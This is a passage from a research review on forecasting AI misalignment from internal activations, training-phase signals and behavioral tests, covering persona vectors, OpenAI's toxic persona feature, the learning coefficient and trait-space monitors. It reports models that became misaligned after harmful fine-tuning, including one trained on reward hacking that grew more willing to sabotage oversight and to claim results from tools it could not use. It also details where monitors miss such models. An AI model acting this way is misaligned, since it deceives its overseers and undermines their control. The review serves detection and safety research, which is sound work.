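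Nghiem and colleagues independently tested whether movement along an "evil" persona vector predicts the rate of misaligned answers. They fitted a regression for each model and applied it to checkpoints from three new datasets. It missed 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 25.5% of the safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.939. Their own seven-trait monitor wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. A 25.5% false-alarm rate is tolerable if an alarm only triggers a behavioral test, but much less so if it stops a training run. Training loss, which developers already track, missed 47.0% of the dangerous checkpoints.

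### OpenAI's toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI searched for relevant directions without choosing a trait first (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They had access to the internals of GPT-4o, which they fine-tuned on insecure code and on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the base model's middle layer. They ranked the features by how much their average activation on 44 test questions rose after the harmful fine-tuning, and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the model with each of these to see which ones changed its behavior, and ten stood out. The strongest activates most on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original GPT-4o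 toward it produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed such answers. In the main comparison, the rise in this feature's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one.

The early-warning claim comes from another experiment, in which the researchers kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the proportion of bad ones.

| Training data | Bad share at which the feature had clearly risen | Misalignment score at that share | Bad share at which misalignment appeared |
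|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| Code | 5% | 0% | 75% |

The behavioral score was 0% where the feature had already risen, and the gap is large, at least for code. But each row compares separately trained, finished models. A model trained on 5% bad code will not go on to become misaligned unless somebody trains it on worse data. The experiment shows that the feature is more sensitive than the behavioral test to contaminated training data, which would be useful to a developer auditing a dataset. It doesn't show how much warning the feature would give, because it didn't track when the feature rose or when misalignment appeared in any one model.

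In the paper's results, the feature seems to change at about the same time as the behavior, rather than before it. When the researchers retrained a misaligned model on correct answers, its misalignment score fell to almost nothing within 35 steps, and the feature's activation fell broadly in line with it.

### How much a score of 0% rules out

The early warning also depends on how sensitive the behavioral test was. OpenAI's grader rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how evil it was, and only a 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. Elsewhere in the paper, a score of 0.1% seems to reflect a single misaligned answer, which implies roughly 1,000 answers per model. If the mixture experiment used as many, a model that scored zero could still have a true misalignment rate of up to about 0.3%, or more if answers to the same question tend to go wrong together. The test may therefore have been too small to catch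 rare misbehavior, which could explain some of the feature's apparent lead.

The test could also have measured the wrong behavior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured several behaviors separately in eight open-weight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and argues that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of prompts. Deception rose especially consistently across the models. In OpenAI's paper, for example, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking, in this case cheating on the unit tests that check a program. The resulting model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature had risen, which the paper offers as suggestive evidence of early warning. However, two other behavioral tests had already found a change, because the model was more willing to sabotage oversight and to claim results from tools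 it couldn't use.

A narrower behavioral test also gave early warning. As the share of insecure code in the training data increased, the model's tendency to write vulnerable code rose before its broad misalignment did. To show that internal measurements are worth the effort, researchers would have to compare the feature with narrow tests like this one, not only with a broad test known to detect the change late.

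*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) sets a similar standard for early warning during training. It fine-tuned models from four families on insecure code, saved frequent checkpoints and ran behavioral tests on each. In the runs that became misaligned, an average of 93% of the task learning came before misalignment appeared. A developer who tests every checkpoint can therefore stop early and keep most of the task learning, without access to activations. This works only for misbehavior that the developer already knows how to test for.

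The toxic persona feature also misses some cases. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on some human-written datasets produced answers that the grader marked as misaligned, but the feature was not very active. The OpenAI researchers think this is a different phenomenon, since those models were also often incoherent. Another limitation is that they chose the feature by studying models they knew to be misaligned. But when they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, it came 58th, high enough for someone reading through the top 100 to notice.

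Harmful training can also produce different kinds of bad character, so a single feature may not track them all. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen 2.5 model on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI. The models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. The models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned description, yet at least one of their ten answers was harmful on 65%, 97% and 92% of the prompts, respectively. In a preliminary analysis, the direction for harmful behavior was nearly at right angles to the direction for self-assessment. A monitor based on how a model describes itself could therefore miss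 three of these six models.

### Trait directions early in pretraining

Finding a trait direction would be a warning if such directions formed only when a model began to misbehave. Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B to see how early directions appear for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

A base model doesn't follow instructions, so they changed the prompts. They described a character named Alex, who is malicious in one version and kind in the other, and had the model continue a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". The rest of the method stayed the same. To test a vector, they steered the model with it and measured how much the judge's trait score rose.

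Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist even earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent sentences. The traits emerged at different times. The effect of the evil vector leveled off by about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, which had gone through every stage of post-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training changes how strongly a model expresses a trait but does not erase the trait's direction. Steering toward evil and sycophancy became less effective mainly at direct preference optimization, a stage that trains a model to prefer some answers over others.

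These findings do not predict that OLMo-3 will behave badly. A model that predicts text has to represent malice to continue a villain's dialogue, and it needs the same representation to recognize and refuse a malicious request. The evil direction was present in the base model and in every chat version, regardless of how readily each one expressed the trait. If every training run produces an evil direction, its existence cannot distinguish runs that end well from runs that end badly, so as a predictor it has an AUROC of 0.5. The position of a model's ordinary activations along the direction, and whether training is shifting it, could be informative.

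Early directions might still be useful as a rough fixed scale for measuring that movement. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, which is far more than chance in a space with thousands of dimensions but means the two mostly point different ways. Vectors also vary with the extraction method. Evil vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, although all three steered the model effectively. In Apertus-8B, a second open model, evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens, most of the way through pretraining, had almost no effect on the chat version. A forecaster who extracted a vector early and never updated it could mistake a change in the direction for a change in the model's character.

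### Forecasting from the training data alone

Internal measures also need to be compared with reading the training data, which takes less effort. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for forecasts made from the training data. Each forecasting question names a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure mode such as deception, and asks whether fine-tuning will significantly increase that failure. The model answers 200 multiple-choice questions before and after fine-tuning to determine the result. An increase counts only if it is significant and exceeds the change that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

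Their forecaster combines four numbers in a logistic regression:

- how often this failure mode emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how coherently the dataset pushes toward this failure, according to a language model that inspects it
- how strongly the dataset pushes toward its worst failure of any kind
- how often the model already chose the misaligned answer before training

The researchers fitted the regression on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, using datasets it had not seen. On 426 held-out cases, the AUROC was 0.801. On a version of the test with equal numbers of yes and no answers, accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.134. Always forecasting the true average of 22% would have scored about 0.173. The forecast is clearly informative,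 but a developer could not yet rely on it to approve a dataset.

Leading language models did much worse when simply asked for a probability, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. Showing them how weaker models had behaved after fine-tuning on the same data raised their AUROCs to between 0.72 and 0.76. Even with this behavioral trend across models, they did worse than the forecaster that read the data.

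These figures all come from supervised fine-tuning on datasets of 1,000 examples, and choosing a bad option on a multiple-choice test is only a proxy for behaving badly. When Chen, Lee and colleagues used the forecasts to filter real training data, models trained on the filtered data usually did better on the multiple-choice test, but a conversational audit showed no clear benefit.

### What an internal measure would have to add

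The forecaster's main weakness is that it uses little information about the model. Three of its four inputs are the same for every model trained on a given dataset. The fourth, the model's earlier rate of misaligned answers, had an AUROC of only 0.410 by itself and added little to the others. Chen, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly estimate how hazardous a dataset is, and that predicting how a particular model will respond to it would take a stronger signal from the model. It seems such a signal could improve the forecasts, because the interaction between model and dataset accounted for up to 40% of the variation in outcomes in their training cases, although that figure includes noise.

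The projection difference is a natural candidate because it depends on the model's own answers and activations. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried another method in *From Data to Behavior*. Before training the model on the candidate data, they ran it on that data and averaged the activations at the last token of each example. They then added a multiple of that average to the model's activations while it answered test questions. If training on the data would push the model toward some behavior, adding this vector may reveal that behavior in advance.

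They tested this on datasets that carry a hidden preference. The text never appears to be about the preferred thing, but fine-tuning a model on the text changes how often the model names that thing as its favorite. The table shows the rates for Qwen3-14B.

| Hidden preference | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
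| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are close. The one for Reagan has the right direction but badly underestimates the change, and the one for New York has the wrong direction. The researchers also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, which a forecaster could not do without knowing the outcome. Still, a keyword search and a language model reading the same data predicted 0% in every case. Activations may be most valuable for data like this, where the text contains nothing suspicious.

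The OpenAI researchers found a related signal in training loss. Steering the original GPT-4o toward the toxic persona lowered its loss on all the datasets of incorrect advice and raised it on almost all the datasets of correct advice. This means the model could fit the incorrect advice better by adopting the toxic persona. The researchers suggest using this change in loss to predict which datasets will cause misalignment, but they scored only how well it separates correct advice from incorrect.

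A fair test would add one of these measures to the data-reading forecaster as a fifth input and score both versions on the same held-out cases. The most informative part would be predicting which models will change when the dataset and failure mode are the same, because only the fourth input, which is weak, differs between those cases. Chen, Lee and colleagues say that the method of Wang, Xu and colleagues can't be applied to proprietary models, which is true for outsiders. But four of their five held-out models have downloadable weights, so researchers could run most of this test now.

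## Phase changes during training as warning signals

A persona vector can track only a trait that someone thought to look for, and a trend fitted to earlier checkpoints holds only if training continues as before. A sign that the network's internal structure is changing in any way would be a more general warning. Developmental interpretability, the study of how mechanisms form and change inside a network during training, has produced several candidate signals. They can reveal large reorganizations, sometimes early, but have so far given little information about dispositions.

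### Why training can proceed in stages

Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares studying how models develop during training to embryology, and analyzing finished models to anatomy. The best-known example of a phase change is the formation of induction heads, attention components that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A", an induction head predicts "B". Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers. In every one with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and the model became much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

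The overall training loss showed only a small bump at that point. Loss averages over many skills, so it can fall smoothly even when a model learns each skill abruptly, as long as it learns them at different times. Olsson and colleagues found the change by measuring one skill separately. They subtracted the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th to measure how much the additional text improved the model's predictions.

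An induction head depends on a component in an earlier layer that tracks the previous token, and neither works alone. To test whether this circuit causes the new ability, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the circuit could form within a single layer. Barez and colleagues report that one-layer models then acquired an ability they otherwise never develop, and that deeper models acquired it sooner.

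### The local learning coefficient

Researchers have used singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed largely by Watanabe, to find such changes without choosing a skill in advance. It covers models in which many different parameter settings compute the same function, as happens in neural networks. Its main quantity for a trained network is the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. The LLC describes how quickly the set of weights that perform almost equally well shrinks as the allowed difference in performance gets smaller.

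Let w* be the trained weights, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

Here c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In simple cases m is 1 and the logarithm drops out.

A model with one parameter w shows what λ measures. The loss w⁴ is much flatter than the loss w² near the minimum at w = 0. With only one parameter, the "volume" is the width of the interval in which the loss stays below ε.

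| Tolerance ε | Width for loss w² | Width for loss w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The widths are 2ε^(1/2) and 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for the flatter w⁴. A parameter that has no effect on the loss contributes 0, because its interval doesn't shrink as ε does. If the data fully determine all d parameters of a model, λ is d/2, and each direction the data leave free lowers it. The LLC therefore measures effective complexity.

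"Flatter" here refers to how slowly the interval shrinks as the tolerance decreases. The loss 0.01 · w² gives an interval ten times as wide as w² does at every tolerance, but both intervals shrink at the same rate, so λ is still 1/2. More generally, the LLC stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes, while ordinary curvature does not.

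### Estimating it by sampling

Nobody can calculate V(ε) directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues introduced an estimator that uses samples instead:

estimated λ = nβ · (average loss of sampled weights − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of training examples, and β controls how strongly the sampling favors low loss. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start from the checkpoint's weights, w*.
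2. Move the weights slightly. The move combines a step downhill on a random batch of data, a pull back toward w*, and random noise.
3. Repeat this many times and record the loss after each move. The weights visited then approximately follow a distribution proportional to exp(−nβ · loss(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²), where γ is the strength of the pull.
4. Average the recorded losses, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

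If many directions are flat, the noise can move the weights without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low. The formula gives the correct values for the one-parameter examples. With nβ = 100 and no pull toward w*, the average loss is 0.005 for w² and 0.0025 for w⁴, and multiplying by 100 gives 1/2 and 1/4.

### The trade-off between loss and complexity

Singular learning theory also offers a reason why learning might proceed in jumps. In Bayesian inference, the posterior distribution shows how plausible each set of weights is given the data. It concentrates in the region with the lowest free energy, F, which for large n is approximately

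F ≈ n · loss + λ · log n

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 30. With 10,000 examples, F is about 5,092 for A and 5,176 for B, so the posterior favors A, the simpler solution. It favors B, the more accurate one, at 40,000 examples, where F is about 20,106 for A and 19,918 for B. The two values of F are equal at about 19,800 examples, and around that point the posterior shifts rapidly from A to B, although neither solution has changed.

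This result concerns Bayesian inference with a growing dataset. Gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights step by step, and researchers don't yet know how closely the two correspond in general. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) found some evidence of a correspondence in small autoencoders, which switch rapidly between ways of encoding data under both Bayesian inference and gradient descent, with sudden changes in the estimated LLC.

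### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small models: a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, and a model with about 50,000 parameters that learned to do linear regression from examples in its prompt. They smoothed each LLC curve, marked a stage boundary wherever it briefly leveled off, and then looked for changes in structure or behavior within each stage.

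| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | the model learned to predict the next token from the current one alone |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | it began using position and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | heads that attend to the previous token developed |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | induction heads formed, and in-context learning appeared |
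| Language 5 | after 17,000 | nothing significant found |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | the model learned the best guess that ignores the examples |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | it learned to use the examples |
| Regression 3 and 4 | 40,000–320,000 | it got worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalization weights fell to zero |
| Regression 5 | after 320,000 | nothing significant found |

Eight of the ten stages matched a recognizable change, and training with other random seeds gave similar divisions. Statistics based on ordinary curvature did not show clear boundaries in the regression model. However, the researchers looked for the changes after drawing the boundaries, and anyone who tracks enough quantities over a long stretch of training will probably find one that changes. A plateau is also easier to recognize after it ends, so a monitor running during training would confirm some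 boundaries late.

The third and fourth regression stages are the most relevant to safety. The model kept improving on typical inputs while getting worse on outliers, so a developer who watched only the ordinary test loss would have seen nothing wrong. The LLC, however, fell noticeably, which means the model was getting simpler. The free-energy example above explains how a model can move to a more complex solution with lower loss, but Hoogland and colleagues consider the falls an open theoretical problem.

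In the language model, an internal change also preceded a behavioral one. The heads that would later form the induction circuit began to work together during the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. In-context learning appeared in the fourth stage, at least 2,000 steps later. But the researchers knew which heads to examine only because they had seen which ones ended up in the circuit.

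### Estimates for larger models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the LLC for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so they compared the estimates with how coarsely they could round a model's weights before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with a higher LLC tolerated less rounding, and the relation was close to linear over much of training. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests sampling methods more directly, using small networks whose exact LLC is known.

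The largest model studied in this line of work by late 2026 seems to be a 9-billion-parameter reward model, and that study used a measure related to the LLC, not the LLC itself. Leading commercial models are probably far larger.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) question whether the standard sampler works at this size. In Pythia-1B, it moved each weight by several times the weight's typical magnitude and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the neighborhood of the trained weights. Pulling the samples toward the trained weights strongly enough to prevent this made the result depend almost entirely on the pull. The researchers instead accepted only samples that left the predictions nearly unchanged.

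They then tested whether this geometry is related to the model's mechanisms. They had already identified a circuit that Pythia-1B uses to match brackets, and they followed all 144 of the model's attention heads and MLPs across 154 checkpoints. For each component, they compared a measure of curvature with how much the model's predictions changed when they removed that component. Changes in the two quantities from one checkpoint to the next had a median correlation of 0.51.

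Ji and colleagues found a correlation of 0.50 between each component's curvature and the median removal effect across the whole model. The curvature measure therefore mostly showed when the model as a whole was changing, rather than which component was changing. A different measure, based on slightly scaling a component's output, did track individual components, though it is close to a small-scale version of the removal test.

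### Grokking and progress measures

The clearest case of an internal quantity changing before test performance does comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it learns to handle new ones. The usual task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Training accuracy soon reaches its maximum, while test accuracy stays near chance for a long time and then rises sharply.

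Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the finished network performs the addition using trigonometric identities, which suit arithmetic that wraps around. They then defined progress measures, numbers that track how far this algorithm has formed, and calculated them at earlier checkpoints. According to Barez and colleagues, the general solution grew steadily while test accuracy was flat. Accuracy jumped once that solution was dominant and training had removed the parts of the network that memorized answers.

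This shows that an internal quantity can give advance warning. But the evidence is retrospective, because Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only after reverse-engineering the trained network. Barez and colleagues also caution that nobody has shown the quantitative results from grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

In at least some language models, an internal change has preceded a change in behavior. In models trained to fill in missing words, attention heads that follow grammatical structure appeared before scores on a grammar test improved. Suppressing those heads delayed the improvement, so they were probably part of its cause.

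Part of an apparent lead can also come from a coarse behavioral test. Suppose a model scores a point only if it gets all ten tokens of an answer right, and its chance of success on each token is independent. As its accuracy per token rises from 80% to 95%, its score rises from 11% to 60%. Steady progress then looks like a jump, and almost any internal measure will seem to have given early warning of it. Some jumps remain when researchers use continuous measures, so coarse scoring doesn't explain them all, but a phase signal should have to predict better than the best available behavioral measure.

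### A signal that comes early in every run

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes a signal that doesn't require taking the network apart or labeling any data. The method fits a set of cluster centers to the network's activations without influencing training. The clusters share a precision β, which is high when they are tight. If the centers all start at the same point, they stay together as long as β is low and split apart once it passes a critical value:

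critical β = 1 / (variance of the activations along their most variable direction)

For instance, if that variance is 4, the critical value is 0.25. The signal is the ratio of β to its critical value. When the ratio passes 1, the activations have enough structure to separate into groups.

Yang tested this on modular addition with three random seeds per setting. Weight decay in the table is a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights.

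| Setting | Step at which the signal crossed | Step at which test accuracy jumped |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 1.0 | 37 | 8,900 |
| Weight decay 0.3 | 36 | 38,150 |
| No weight decay | 36 | never (within 50,000 steps) |
| Half of the data used for training, not 30% | 54 | 1,250 |

In the first row, the lead time is almost 8,900 steps. But the signal also crossed at step 36 in runs that never generalized, so it can't distinguish runs that will generalize from runs that won't. The time of crossing also doesn't help predict when the jump will come, since the setting with the latest crossing in the table had the earliest jump.

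Weight decay does predict the timing of the jump, since the number of steps beforehand was roughly proportional to (weight decay)^−1.23. Yang argues that the signal and the weight decay together forecast the outcome thousands of steps ahead. But the signal crossed in every run, so weight decay alone would have given the same forecast.

Yang's other main test used a small image model that learns without labels, trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data). In two altered runs, the signal diverged from the normal run's at epoch 2. Their cluster accuracy, which measures how well groups of activations match the true image categories, diverged only about eight epochs later. The early divergence came before a failure in one run and an improvement in the other. The run without a safeguard against collapse finished with a cluster accuracy of about 25%, compared with 55% for the normal run, while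 the run with smaller batches finished at about 70%.

Yang acknowledges using only one seed per condition and choosing the thresholds after seeing the results. A single normal run can't show how much two normal runs would differ by chance. The comparison also requires a normal run, which the developer of a very large model is unlikely to have, because that would mean training the model twice.

A better-replicated result comes from training sparse autoencoders on activations from a small Pythia model. Yang scored each feature by how consistently it responded to one part of speech, such as nouns. Features that scored in the top tenth after 5% of training averaged 0.82 at the end, compared with 0.47 for those in the bottom tenth. The pattern held across three seeds. Early internal measurements can therefore help forecast later ones, but this result is not evidence of how the language model itself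 will behave.

### An abrupt change in Pythia-1.4B

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures a reorganization in an actual language model. It calculates two numbers from the activations for each document and layer. The first is how far the document's average activation lies from those of other documents, relative to the variation within the document. The second is the effective number of directions in which its tokens' activations vary.

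Plotted against each other, these numbers trace a path as a document passes through the layers. In eight trained models from five families, the paths all settled in the same small region, which Song and colleagues call the working phase. In untrained networks, most paths drifted away from it. The researchers describe the movement from layer to layer as

next move = α · (previous move) + push that depends on position + noise

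The inertia coefficient α measures how much a path continues in the same direction. It was about 0.29 in the untrained networks and about 0 in the trained ones.

They then examined 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer states in the working phase jumped from almost zero to the vast majority, and α dropped to near zero. There was no checkpoint between these steps, so the data can't show which changed first. Measuring both also helps. At step 0, the deep-layer states were already in the working phase, but only because the paths happened to be passing through it, and the high α showed that the network was untrained.

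This has limited use as a warning. Their plot of the transition includes no behavioral measure, so it gives no lead time for any behavior. Step 512 is also less than 0.4% of the way through a 143,000-step training run, when the model is far too immature to test for something like sycophancy. Ji and colleagues found a related pattern in the smaller Pythia-1B. A measure of how far the loss departs from simple curvature peaked between steps 128 and 512, while the model's ability to match brackets improved only gradually throughout training. A real early reorganization may therefore have no obvious connection to the behavior a forecaster cares about.

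### What behavioral evidence must supply

Because the LLC and the other phase signals don't depend on any particular behavior, they are general but can't identify which behavior has changed. Hoogland and colleagues present this generality as an advantage and acknowledge that researchers must still interpret any detected change. In their models, one shift in the LLC accompanied a new ability and another accompanied worse performance on outliers, but someone with only the LLC curve could not have told which was which.

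Behavioral tests have to fill this gap. A sensible procedure would be to test the checkpoints on either side of a suspected transition for a fixed list of dispositions and see which rates changed, in which direction and by how much. If a rate changed, the forecaster should stop extrapolating from the checkpoints before the transition. The same tests on checkpoints far from any transition would show how often rates change anyway. Used this way, a phase signal is useful even if it provides no lead time, because it helps a developer decide when to run expensive tests.

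The absence of a signal is much weaker evidence. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to produce visible plateaus in the LLC. A model's disposition may change without any large reorganization, because fine-tuning can shift its activations along a trait direction that already exists. Phase signals may therefore be better suited to detecting new capabilities than new dispositions.

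A more specific version of the LLC could help. Barez and colleagues describe a method that varies only the weights of one attention head, or measures the loss on only one type of data. In a two-layer model, heads of the same type had similar curves over training, and the data-specific version showed that some heads mattered far more than others for code. Researchers could measure the loss on examples of honest and deceptive answers, which would tie the measurement to a disposition. So far the method takes a lot of compute, and researchers have demonstrated it only on toy models.

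### Work on alignment-relevant behavior

Very little research connects phase signals to alignment, apart from studies of the onset of emergent misalignment in fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues write that nobody has used the LLC to predict a transition in any kind of behavior before it happened. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory and the estimator to reinforcement learning, a necessary step because developers shape many dispositions at that stage.

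The most practical result uses susceptibilities, which rely on the same kind of sampling as the LLC. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, studied a reward model, a network that scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. Reward models often prefer long or heavily formatted answers, even when a plainer answer is better. The researchers sampled weights near the trained ones and calculated, for every pair of answers in the training data,

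susceptibility = −covariance(benchmark loss, loss on this pair − average training loss)

A negative value means that giving the pair more weight in training should lower the benchmark loss. The researchers solved for the weights that would most directly reduce the reliance on style, then retrained the model on the reweighted data.

On questions where the better answer has the plainer style, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five seeds. On questions where the better answer also has the richer style, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The model became less biased toward style while its overall accuracy barely changed, which is roughly what the researchers had intended. The same data weights also reduced the bias in Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, with no new sampling.

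This is arguably closer to forecasting a disposition than any of the phase signals, because it used measurements around one model to predict how a disposition would change in another model not yet trained. But it predicts only the effect of a deliberate change to the data, so it would not help a developer foresee a disposition that emerges unexpectedly while the data stay the same.

Barez and colleagues also describe a forecast of reward hacking, which occurs when a model's training reward keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. Abahana and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to several diagnostics recorded during reinforcement learning, including the reward model's uncertainty, how far the trained model had drifted from its starting point, and the diversity of its outputs. The fitted model predicted future reward hacking with an AUROC of 0.82. Output diversity is a behavioral measure,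 and none of the three diagnostics requires an estimate of the LLC. A natural next experiment would test whether adding the LLC to the same forecast improves the AUROC.

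## Joining internal readings and behavior in one forecast

A phase signal can show that a network is changing but not which behavior will change, and a count of bad acts gives no warning before the first one. A combined forecast is meant to address both weaknesses by using a regression fitted on models with both internal readings and behavioral results. Most of the parts needed for such a forecast exist, but no published study seems to have used both kinds of evidence to forecast a disposition of a later model version.

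### The combined model

Let r be the rate of some behavior at a later checkpoint or in a later version. The simplest combined model is a logistic regression:

log(r / (1 − r)) = a + b · S + c · z

S is the capability factor, z is the internal measure (for example, a score along a trait direction), and the forecaster records both before r is known. The regression estimates a, b and c. The left side is the log-odds of the behavior, which is 0 at a rate of 50%, about −2.2 at 10% and about −4.6 at 1%. Log-odds can take any value, so the forecast rate stays between 0 and 100%. Each extra unit of z multiplies the odds by e^c.

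A forecaster usually also knows the current rate of the behavior and should include it as another input. A model that cheats in 10% of runs today will probably cheat in about 10% next month, so if the regression left out the current rate, a probe that only detects today's cheating would appear to predict future cheating well.

The test that matters is whether adding z lowers the error on checkpoints or models that played no part in the fitting. Error on the old models is no guide, because an extra input almost never makes a fit worse. Suppose a forecaster fits the regression twice, with and without z, and applies both versions to three new models:

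| New model | Actual rate | Forecast without z | Forecast with z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Second | 14% | 6% | 11% |
| Third | 10% | 9% | 8% |

The average error falls from 4 percentage points to 2, even though the forecast for the third model gets worse. Comparing average errors is the right test, but three models are too few to rule out luck.

The forecaster should also hold out whole training runs, and preferably whole datasets or models. Two checkpoints ten steps apart are nearly the same network, so fitting on one and testing on the other is a weak test. A single developer's series of models can't support the regression. Three coefficients can fit any three versions exactly, and if S and z both rise with every release, the forecaster can't tell which one is responsible. The forecaster therefore has to pool many training runs, or many developers' models.

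### Three clean tests and a rising reading

An internal measure should help most when behavioral tests find no bad acts, but that is also when it is easiest to misuse. Suppose three successive versions each commit 0 bad acts in 200 trials. At 95% confidence, each version's true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, since (1 − 0.015)²⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Suppose also that the internal reading rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.9, and the trend suggests about 1.3 for the next version. The rise alone does not show that the next version will commit more bad acts.

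Leaving out S for simplicity, here are three curves that all fit the data:

| Log-odds of a bad act | Rate at 0.2 | Rate at 0.5 | Rate at 0.9 | Chance of 600 clean trials | Forecast at 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6.9 (flat) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 55% | 0.1% |
| −14 + 10z (rising) | under 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.67% | 25% | 27% |
| −6 − 3z (falling) | 0.14% | 0.06% | 0.02% | 66% | under 0.01% |

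The forecasts for the next version range from practically never to more than one trial in four. The data don't show which forecast is right, though if anything the falling curve fits them slightly better. A falling curve is possible, because a direction for malice might grow stronger as a model gets better at recognizing malicious requests and refusing them. An ordinary regression wouldn't help, because lower rates always fit a row of zeros better. It would push the rate toward zero without settling on a slope.

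The forecaster lacks data from models that misbehaved. Suppose three other models have readings of 1.5, 1.75 and 2.0 on the same scale and commit 9, 24 and 54 bad acts in 200 trials each. A logistic curve with log-odds of roughly −9 + 4z, where z is the reading, fits these results and gives about a one-in-three chance of the 600 clean trials from the developer's own models. At a reading of 1.3, the curve gives a rate of about 2.2%, or around four bad acts in 200 trials. No bad acts in those 200 trials would have only about a 1% chance under this curve, so that result would be strong evidence against the calibration. The forecast assumes that a given reading means the same thing in the calibration models as in the developer's own.

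### A monitor built from seven trait directions

The most complete real example of such a calibration is Nghiem and colleagues' trait-space monitor, which checks for emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. It tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence.

The researchers write five system prompts that express each trait and five that express its opposite, and pair each prompt with the same 30 questions. They record the activation at the last token before the model answers, which gives 150 activations per side. The trait's direction, d, is the difference between the two averages, scaled to unit length. They compute all seven directions on the starting model and keep them fixed.

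At each checkpoint, the researchers run 115 neutral prompts, such as a request to explain backpropagation or advice for someone who feels lonely, and average the activations into one vector h. The drift along a trait is

drift = (h(checkpoint) − h(start)) · d / ‖h(start)‖

Dividing by the length of the starting vector makes models comparable, since their typical activations differ in size by a factor of about 80. Each checkpoint then has seven numbers. A single axis explains 78.6% of the variation between runs and corresponds mainly to less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. However, two Llama runs ended at nearly the same point on this axis, although one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%. Distinguishing them required the full seven-number profiles.

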